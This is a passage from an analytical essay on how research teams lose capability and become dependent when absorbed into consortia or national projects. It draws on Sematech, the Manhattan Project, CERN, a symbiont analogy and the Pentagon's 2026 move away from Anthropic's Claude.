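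Cohen and Levinthal think the damage can become permanent in a fast-moving field, a condition they call lockout. A firm that has stopped investing may not recognise the early signs that a technology is becoming important, so it sees no reason to resume. If it does notice, it has more to learn than before, and catching up costs more. They mention the economist Robert Reich's worry that the chemical company Monsanto could not easily return to making a type of silicon once it had stopped.

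Hiring experts or buying another firm helps less than one might expect. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, partly because they have to learn the company's own equipment and habits, and whom to ask. Most of this is unwritten, so it is hard to pass on once the people who knew it have left.

Cohen and Levinthal tested part of the theory with research spending data from more than 1,300 business units. University research is usually less tailored to a company's needs than information from an equipment supplier, so a company needs more expertise of its own to use it. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where university knowledge matters. Cohen and Levinthal found that they did, and that firms also spent more where basic science mattered than where most applied sciences did.

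These results support the idea that firms invest in the ability to learn, but they are not evidence of lockout. To test for lockout, a study would have to follow firms that had stopped doing research and check whether they could start again.

The theory predicts that a firm that hands a function to a partner should manage well at first, because its own staff still know enough to check what the partner supplies. Problems should appear later, when the field has moved on and those people have left or fallen behind. Keeping even a small active research group should delay these problems. Cohen and Levinthal similarly advise that members of joint ventures also fund enough research of their own to use the venture's results.

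### Sematech

Fourteen US semiconductor companies formed the Sematech consortium in 1987, when Japanese competitors were gaining ground. It worked on better ways of making chips but did not design or sell any. The Department of Defense paid a little under half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members generally contributed 1% of their semiconductor sales, up to $15 million each. They also lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months at a time. Members could still do their own research and could leave with two years' notice.

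Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, studied how membership in Sematech affected companies' total research spending. Membership might have raised spending if it committed companies to research that also helped their rivals, which each would otherwise have left to others. It might have lowered spending if sharing results spared members from repeating the same experiments. Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 members.

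| | Research spending as a share of sales, before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other firms | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending rose after Sematech began, but other firms' spending rose much more. Some of the difference could come from new, research-heavy firms entering the industry. After allowing for differences between firms and years, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership had reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. If 1.4% is typical, the members in their sample spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have otherwise.

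In their model, sharing could easily save this much. Suppose all 14 members are the same size and pay 1% of sales, and the government matches their payments. Sematech's budget then equals 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of that budget is worth just 8.6 cents of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research spending by 2.4% of sales without losing anything. After paying its 1%, it saves 1.4% of sales.

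The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalysed the data and found that Irwin and Klenow had published two sets of results with their headings swapped. Twelve of the original 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. One estimated reduction of about one percentage point almost vanished when Flamm and Wang reran the calculation. They added 46 firms and five years of data, but the results remained imprecise. They conclude, with reservations, that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

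Flamm and Wang also point out that sharing can lead to more research. Suppose two firms each need to spend $30 million on preliminary work and $40 million on a product that will earn $60 million. Neither will start, because each would lose $10 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $55 million and makes a profit of $5 million.

Research spending is therefore a poor measure of ability, since it can fall when a firm stops wasting money or when it stops doing something important. Productivity would be a better guide, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates were too imprecise to show whether Sematech raised or lowered it. Intel, which paid Sematech about $17 million a year, believed the consortium had saved it $200 to $300 million by improving production.

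Sematech is a mild form of integration. Members still spent about 11% of sales on research, so they did most of it themselves and had people who could use the consortium's results. Executives also said that its technology spread most easily through personal contact, and they valued the scheme for lending staff. This is consistent with the idea that absorptive capacity matters, but it provides little evidence about a merger in which companies hand over whole research teams.

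### The Manhattan Project and CERN

Tighter integration has also produced major results. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. A civilian commission took over in January 1947.

The project had one chain of command but pursued several approaches at once. Some teams tried different ways of enriching uranium while others made plutonium in reactors. The Los Alamos laboratory worked on two types of bomb. In 1944 its physicists realised that the simpler type, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium from reactors. The laboratory then shifted much of its effort to implosion, the other type, which a smaller group had already begun to study. Without that earlier work, the plutonium bomb would probably have taken longer.

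Many of the leading scientists returned to universities after the war, while Los Alamos continued under a new director. The chemical company DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, withdrew in 1946. In 1950 it agreed to build and run more reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. DuPont had kept its ordinary business throughout, so it still had a large engineering organisation and could take up nuclear work again after four years.

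CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has lasted far longer. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and most of the physicists who use its accelerators still work for universities and institutes at home. Two groups, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors for its largest collider, so each could check the other's result when both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson.

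European physicists now depend on CERN for their largest experiments. Britain closed its two particle physics accelerators, NINA and Nimrod, in the late 1970s and concentrated on CERN. But its accelerator engineers kept their skills, and in the 1980s they opened ISIS, a new machine for studying materials, on the Nimrod site.

Both projects are famous because they succeeded, so they show what integration can achieve but not how often it succeeds. Neither absorbed a whole group of competing companies. DuPont and the universities lent people and expertise to a shared project and continued their other work.

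### Loss, dependence and recovery

There is good evidence that absorbed research teams can lose originality, at least when they join a conglomerate. Seru's comparison with failed mergers makes it unlikely that buyers just chose weak targets. The evidence does not show that larger organisations do worse research in general, since the combined company may gain what the acquired team loses.

Dependence is harder to establish. Seru found that conglomerates formed more alliances and joint ventures after these mergers, and that about 40% of the decline in novelty came from cases in which the buyer later formed such partnerships. Buyers may have been moving their riskier research outside the company, which would make them rely more on partners. But the merged firms' stock market and accounting performance was no worse, so the arrangement may have suited them.

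Sematech's members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and contributed more than before. They evidently found the consortium useful, but companies that could no longer manage alone would also have kept paying. Biologists can test how much a host needs a symbiont by removing it, and the nearest equivalent here is a member leaving. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved away from its original research. Micron later became one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, so at least one member could do without Sematech after about four years of membership.

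Customers can also become dependent. Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas left the US government with fewer companies able to design its combat aircraft, whether or not the engineers became less capable.

Recovery has the least evidence of the three. The early harm that Puranam, Singh and Zollo found faded, but those firms recovered as parts of a larger company, so their recovery does not show that they could have left it. DuPont left and could still build reactors, but it had been absorbed only in part and for a few years. A better test would be to follow research teams that spent a decade inside another organisation and then had to work alone, preferably in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

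## Which parts of the biological account apply to AI developers

Comparing AI developers to symbionts with decaying genomes is an argument by analogy. Companies have no genomes, and the history of *Buchnera* is not evidence about what will happen to them. The analogy can help identify which losses to look for, and it can support a cautious prediction where the same cause operates in both cases. The causes match more closely for some mechanisms than for others, so each mechanism needs its own comparison.

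### What biologists have claimed about AI

Evolutionary biologists have already compared AI to a symbiotic partner, but they paired it with humanity. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as a single individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their article, which uses the origin of the eukaryotic cell as a precedent.

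The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, in which people would supply reproduction and energy and AI would be the hub for information. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions might find it increasingly hard to manage without it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg consider it hard to predict whether such a union would be beneficial.

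In his 2026 article, Rainey describes three ways this might happen. AI systems that never reproduce could change the conditions under which people evolve, for example by influencing how they communicate. AI systems that do reproduce could enter partnerships with people, as one microbe once did with another. Or children could inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use. Rainey had argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that such inheritance requires only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

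*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that a union of people and AI would count as a new evolutionary individual only if it varied, reproduced and passed on its organisation. If a developer joined a national project, the merged organisation would not meet this condition because it would have no offspring.

Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change that if companies stored their routines and knowledge in AI systems and used copies of those systems to start similar companies. This is the closest he comes to discussing AI developers, but it concerns businesses that use AI, not governments that absorb AI developers. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) also applies ideas about selection to firms that use AI agents. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality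 to cognitive integration*, asks what more a union of people and AI would need to count as a single thinking individual.

Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a union may not end up in charge of it. People created AI but could become subordinate to it, as the ancestor of mitochondria became subordinate to the nucleus. By the same reasoning, a developer could supply a national project's essential technology and have little say in how the project used it. Rainey does not make this claim about developers, and only evidence about organisations could support it.

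### Comparing the mechanisms

The table shows how closely each biological mechanism matches its nearest equivalent in AI development. A strong match means a similar cause could produce a similar result in a developer. In a partial match, the cause or the result differs in an important way. A weak match is mostly superficial.

| In symbionts | In AI development | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
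| Recombination brings in working genes | Staff movement and publication bring in working methods | Partial | Both can repair a fault with outside knowledge, but a developer can search for what it needs |
| Separate lineages preserve different genes | Independent research programmes preserve different methods | Strong | If one method fails, another team already has an alternative |
| A bottleneck leaves few variants | Officials approve one model or training method | Weak | Variety falls in both, but officials choose for a reason and can keep the rejected versions |
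| DNA repair corrects errors | Internal critics and outside auditors find errors | Partial | Losing either does most of its harm later, but critics have no intact copy to work from |
| Relaxed selection lets unneeded genes decay | A developer stops practising skills that the state supplies | Strong | Neither has much to preserve an ability that someone else provides |
| Host compensation makes up for a symbiont's defects | A state builds its services around one developer | Partial | Both make separation harder, but the state may be adapting to the developer's strengths |

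Exchange helps only if the teams differ. Recombination between identical genomes changes nothing, and two developers that train their models in the same way have little to teach each other. A single national project could reduce exchange by restricting where researchers can work and keeping results secret, and reduce variety by choosing one method for everyone.

The bottleneck in *Buchnera* transmission is only a weak match for how AI models are chosen, because chance largely decides which bacteria enter an embryo, while officials can test several models and approve the best. The approved model could still have a fault that nobody notices because no other model is in use for comparison. That danger comes from relying on one design and has little to do with genetic drift.

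Losing critics and auditors resembles losing DNA repair genes mainly because the harm is delayed. A developer that dismisses its internal critics may release its next model sooner, and the errors they would have caught appear later. Managers under pressure therefore have little immediate reason to keep them, much as selection on repair genes is weak. But a developer is not necessarily worse off if someone else does this work. Mitochondria depend on repair enzymes encoded by nuclear genes, and a well-staffed state auditor might find more errors than a company's own reviewers.

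Relaxed selection is a strong match for what can happen to AI developers, even though genes and skills disappear in different ways. Mutations destroy an unneeded gene, while a company loses a skill when people leave, fall out of practice or fail to keep up with the field. In both cases the loss is hard to see in everyday performance because the host is doing the work. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts much the same loss without drawing on biology.

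### The Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a state can depend on one AI developer. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US Department of Defense approved for classified military networks. Until the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI provider in the department's classified cloud, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

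By then, staff and contractors had built much of their work around Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that this work included parts of Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. Other users would lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data, and some went back to doing such work by hand in Microsoft Excel. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

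The department took a little over seven months, more than a month past its deadline. Accounts differ on how the change went. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved. He said Maven had switched months earlier.

By contrast, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in wide use shortly before the department announced that it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official, took the delay as a sign that such tools are "not just plug and play".

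Technical difficulty caused some of the delay, but Military Times found that some staff were also deliberately slow because they expected the two sides to settle. The court rulings were also mixed. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a California judge sided with Anthropic in August on broader federal restrictions, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company.

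The episode resembles experiments in which biologists remove a symbiont to see how its host copes. The department lost time and productivity but kept working, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply other models. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, though he had an interest in defending the change. If the American developers had already merged into one national project, the department would have had no comparable American replacement.

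Host compensation is still only a partial match, because aphids adapted to make up for *Buchnera*'s defects, while the Pentagon had mostly adapted to a product its staff liked. The Pentagon's situation more closely resembles the way aphid embryos came to need *Buchnera* for their own development. The episode also provides little evidence about whether developers lose abilities. Anthropic was a contractor with its own staff and models, and it could refuse the department's terms even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue over the dispute.

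### Why the ratchet comparison fails

Muller's ratchet depends on losses that are practically irreversible. A developer, by contrast, can store an old model's weights and code and reload them unchanged years later. It can also return to its previous training method if a new one turns out badly, hire people with a missing skill, or copy a method that a rival has published. The ratchet therefore does not operate where a developer can recover what it lost from records, by hiring or by copying.

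Genetic drift does not carry over either, because a handful of developers is not a population of reproducing organisms. Suppose one of five developers adopts a method that makes it 10% less successful. Under the fixation formula used earlier for bacteria, that method would have a 13% chance of spreading to all five, compared with 20% for a method that makes no difference. But the formula assumes that variants spread by reproduction and chance, while developers can compare results before they adopt a method. All five might still make the same mistake, but the cause would be something other than drift, perhaps a fashion they all follow or a flawed test they all trust.

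The time scales also differ enormously. The *Buchnera* of the pea aphid is estimated to lose, on average, about a tenth of a base pair of DNA every five years. A national project might last only five years, which is far too short for anything like the slow accumulation of mutations but long enough for most of a team to leave.

People can also foresee harm and act before it happens. A company can pay for a skill that it expects to need later, whereas natural selection cannot preserve a gene for the use it will have in a century.

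### Why the dependence comparison holds

Foresight does less to prevent dependence, because each step towards it can make sense. If a national body offers better security than a developer can afford, keeping its own security team looks wasteful. The developer's managers may know they are giving something up and reasonably decide the savings are worth it. After several such decisions, the developer may be unable to leave, although nobody chose that outcome.

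Records preserve skills less well than they preserve models. A developer can store every line of code and still lose the people who know why the code works, which warnings to ignore and whom to ask when something fails. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that much of this knowledge is unwritten.

A developer can be trapped by dependency even when the loss of an ability is reversible in principle, if rebuilding that ability would take longer than the developer can survive without it. For example, a company that needs 18 months to rebuild something but has money for only 12 cannot leave its consortium or national project.

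Rehiring and copying also require someone outside the project to hire or copy, so they protect a developer well when it has several independent rivals but poorly when all of them have joined the same project. A merger could therefore remove two of the main reasons to think companies recover more easily than bacteria.

Research on firms already explains how companies lose skills and come to depend on suppliers, which makes the biology mostly unnecessary. It is still useful as a reminder to examine both partners, since the state can also lose the ability to leave, and as a warning against treating dependence as proof of benefit.

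### A hypothetical developer after five years

A hypothetical developer moves its security, computing and evaluation (testing models for faults and dangerous abilities) to a national body for five years. It still designs its models and employs all of its researchers. The numbers below are invented to show how the process could work.

The arrangement works well in the first year. The national body has more security specialists than the developer could hire, and its data centre is larger. The developer keeps 50 people who know the transferred work well enough to check it. A fifth of those remaining leave each year, and the developer does not replace them because the national body is doing the job well. About 32 are left after two years and 16 after five.

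Those 16 have also fallen behind, because the models they used to test were less capable and they have never defended a system like the one the national body now runs. The researchers are still good at designing models because they do it every day, but they have written their software for the national body's computers, and the newer researchers have never trained a model anywhere else.

After five years the developer wants to leave. It expects to rebuild its security in six months and its evaluation in nine, working on both at once. If it has to build its own data centre, that will take two years, but it can last only one year without training a new model, so it is trapped. If it can rent enough computing within three months, it can leave after nine months. Whether a developer with these losses can leave may therefore depend on whether a cloud company outside the project has spare computing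 capacity.

The state has also come to depend on the developer. Forty public services now use its models, and each would need six months of adaptation and certification before it could use another. If officials can convert eight services at a time, replacing the developer everywhere would take two and a half years. The national body's staff know how to guard, test and run the models, but they have never designed one. If the researchers left, the state could keep using the models it had but would struggle to improve them.

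Ordinary results would reveal little of this, because the models might still improve and the services might still run smoothly, just as an aphid with *Buchnera* looks healthy. Someone would have to remove the partner's help temporarily to discover a loss. The table lists some ways to do that safely.

| Possible loss | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The developer can no longer protect its models | Outside specialists try to steal a dummy file from a system that the developer guards alone |
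| The developer can no longer evaluate its models | Its own staff look for faults that outsiders have planted in a model |
| The developer can no longer train models elsewhere | Its researchers train a small model on rented computers |
| The state can no longer run services without the developer | Officials run one service on another company's model for a month |
| The state can no longer judge a developer's work | State evaluators test an unfamiliar model, and independent experts check their findings |

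The developer and the state should run the same tests before the transfer, because a poor result after five years is hard to interpret without a baseline. If Harris and Harris are right that security at today's companies is weak, a developer that fails the security test may never have been able to pass it. Passing a test with a small model does not prove that a developer can train one of the largest, which is much harder.

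The tests would also help distinguish lost capacity from dependence. If evaluators find every planted fault but cannot work without the national body's computers, they are still competent but depend on that body.

### Safeguards and their costs

The conditions that protect some symbionts from decay suggest four safeguards for AI developers: exchange between teams, a second independent programme, outside checks and a tested ability to separate. The biology does not prove that any of these would work in an organisation. The reasons to expect them to help come mostly from what is known about firms and from the Pentagon's experience.

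Exchange between teams costs little, but it conflicts with secrecy. Suppose each person who knows a project's methods has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 18% with 200 such people and about 63% with 1,000. Since protection against theft is one of the main arguments for a national project, its managers would have good reason to keep teams apart.

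A compromise would be to let vetted researchers move between teams inside the project, and to publish what they learn about faults in AI systems but not the weights or the most sensitive training methods. This would preserve some exchange, though outside scientists would see only part of the work. Nobody knows how much exchange a research organisation needs. The bacteria of vesicomyid clams seem to have avoided the worst decay with only rare movement between hosts, but this does not establish that a little exchange would be enough for researchers.

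Restricted systems can also slow people down. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on the military's platform or connect it to an email inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it concerns software limits rather than secrecy between researchers, but a highly secure project would probably impose similar limits on its staff.

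The Pentagon provides the best practical argument for a second independent programme. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. A second programme costs money, uses computing and gives spies another target. If the second programme received a fifth of the available computing, and progress depended only on computing, the main programme would take 25% longer to do the same work.

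A second programme is worth that price only if it is independent, with its own managers and the freedom to choose different methods. Two teams that use the same data, training method and tests may share the same faults, in which case the state has paid for the same approach twice.

Outside checks take time, and each auditor is another person who could leak secrets. Auditors also need enough expertise to recognise a problem, so they have to do some research themselves or hire people who recently have. If the project pays them and controls what they see, they may become reluctant to criticise it. Funding from another source, such as a legislature, would reduce that pressure, but auditors would still need a legal right to access the models.

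The ability to separate needs regular practice, because a written plan can go out of date without anyone noticing. The Pentagon ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic only after deciding to leave. Such a survey takes little effort and would have been useful much earlier. Rehearsals like those in the table take more effort, because staff have to interrupt their normal work and the developer has to maintain some abilities it rarely uses.

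This spending is insurance. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years, to keep small security and evaluation teams in practice. If leaving a consortium or national project without those teams would cost an extra $2 billion, the spending is worthwhile as long as the chance of having to leave during those five years is above 10%. That chance is hard to estimate but not negligible. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out within about eight months of announcing a $200 million contract.

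The right to leave creates a security problem because departing researchers take their knowledge with them. A project could require them to wait before joining a rival, or forbid them to use certain methods. Stricter rules make the right to leave less useful, so a project cannot have complete secrecy while its members are completely free to go.

Supporters of integration could accept all of these drawbacks and reply that better security and fewer dangerous races justify some loss of adaptability. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of the 2025 article, Hochberg similarly says that many great evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". Mitochondria and the cells that contain them are the obvious example.

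The reply is partly reasonable, since the ability to leave has little value to a developer that will never need to. But biologists know mostly about the unions that lasted, because those that failed early left few traces. A union can also be stable while one partner does badly in it. Whether it is fair for a developer to give up the ability to leave therefore depends on how likely the partners are to disagree and who should prevail when they do.

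Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it could survive without the contract. A developer that relied on the state for its security, evaluation and computing would find it much harder to refuse. People who think an elected government should decide how the military uses AI may see this difficulty as an advantage, while people who want developers to be able to resist a government's demands will see it as one of the biggest disadvantages of relying on the state.
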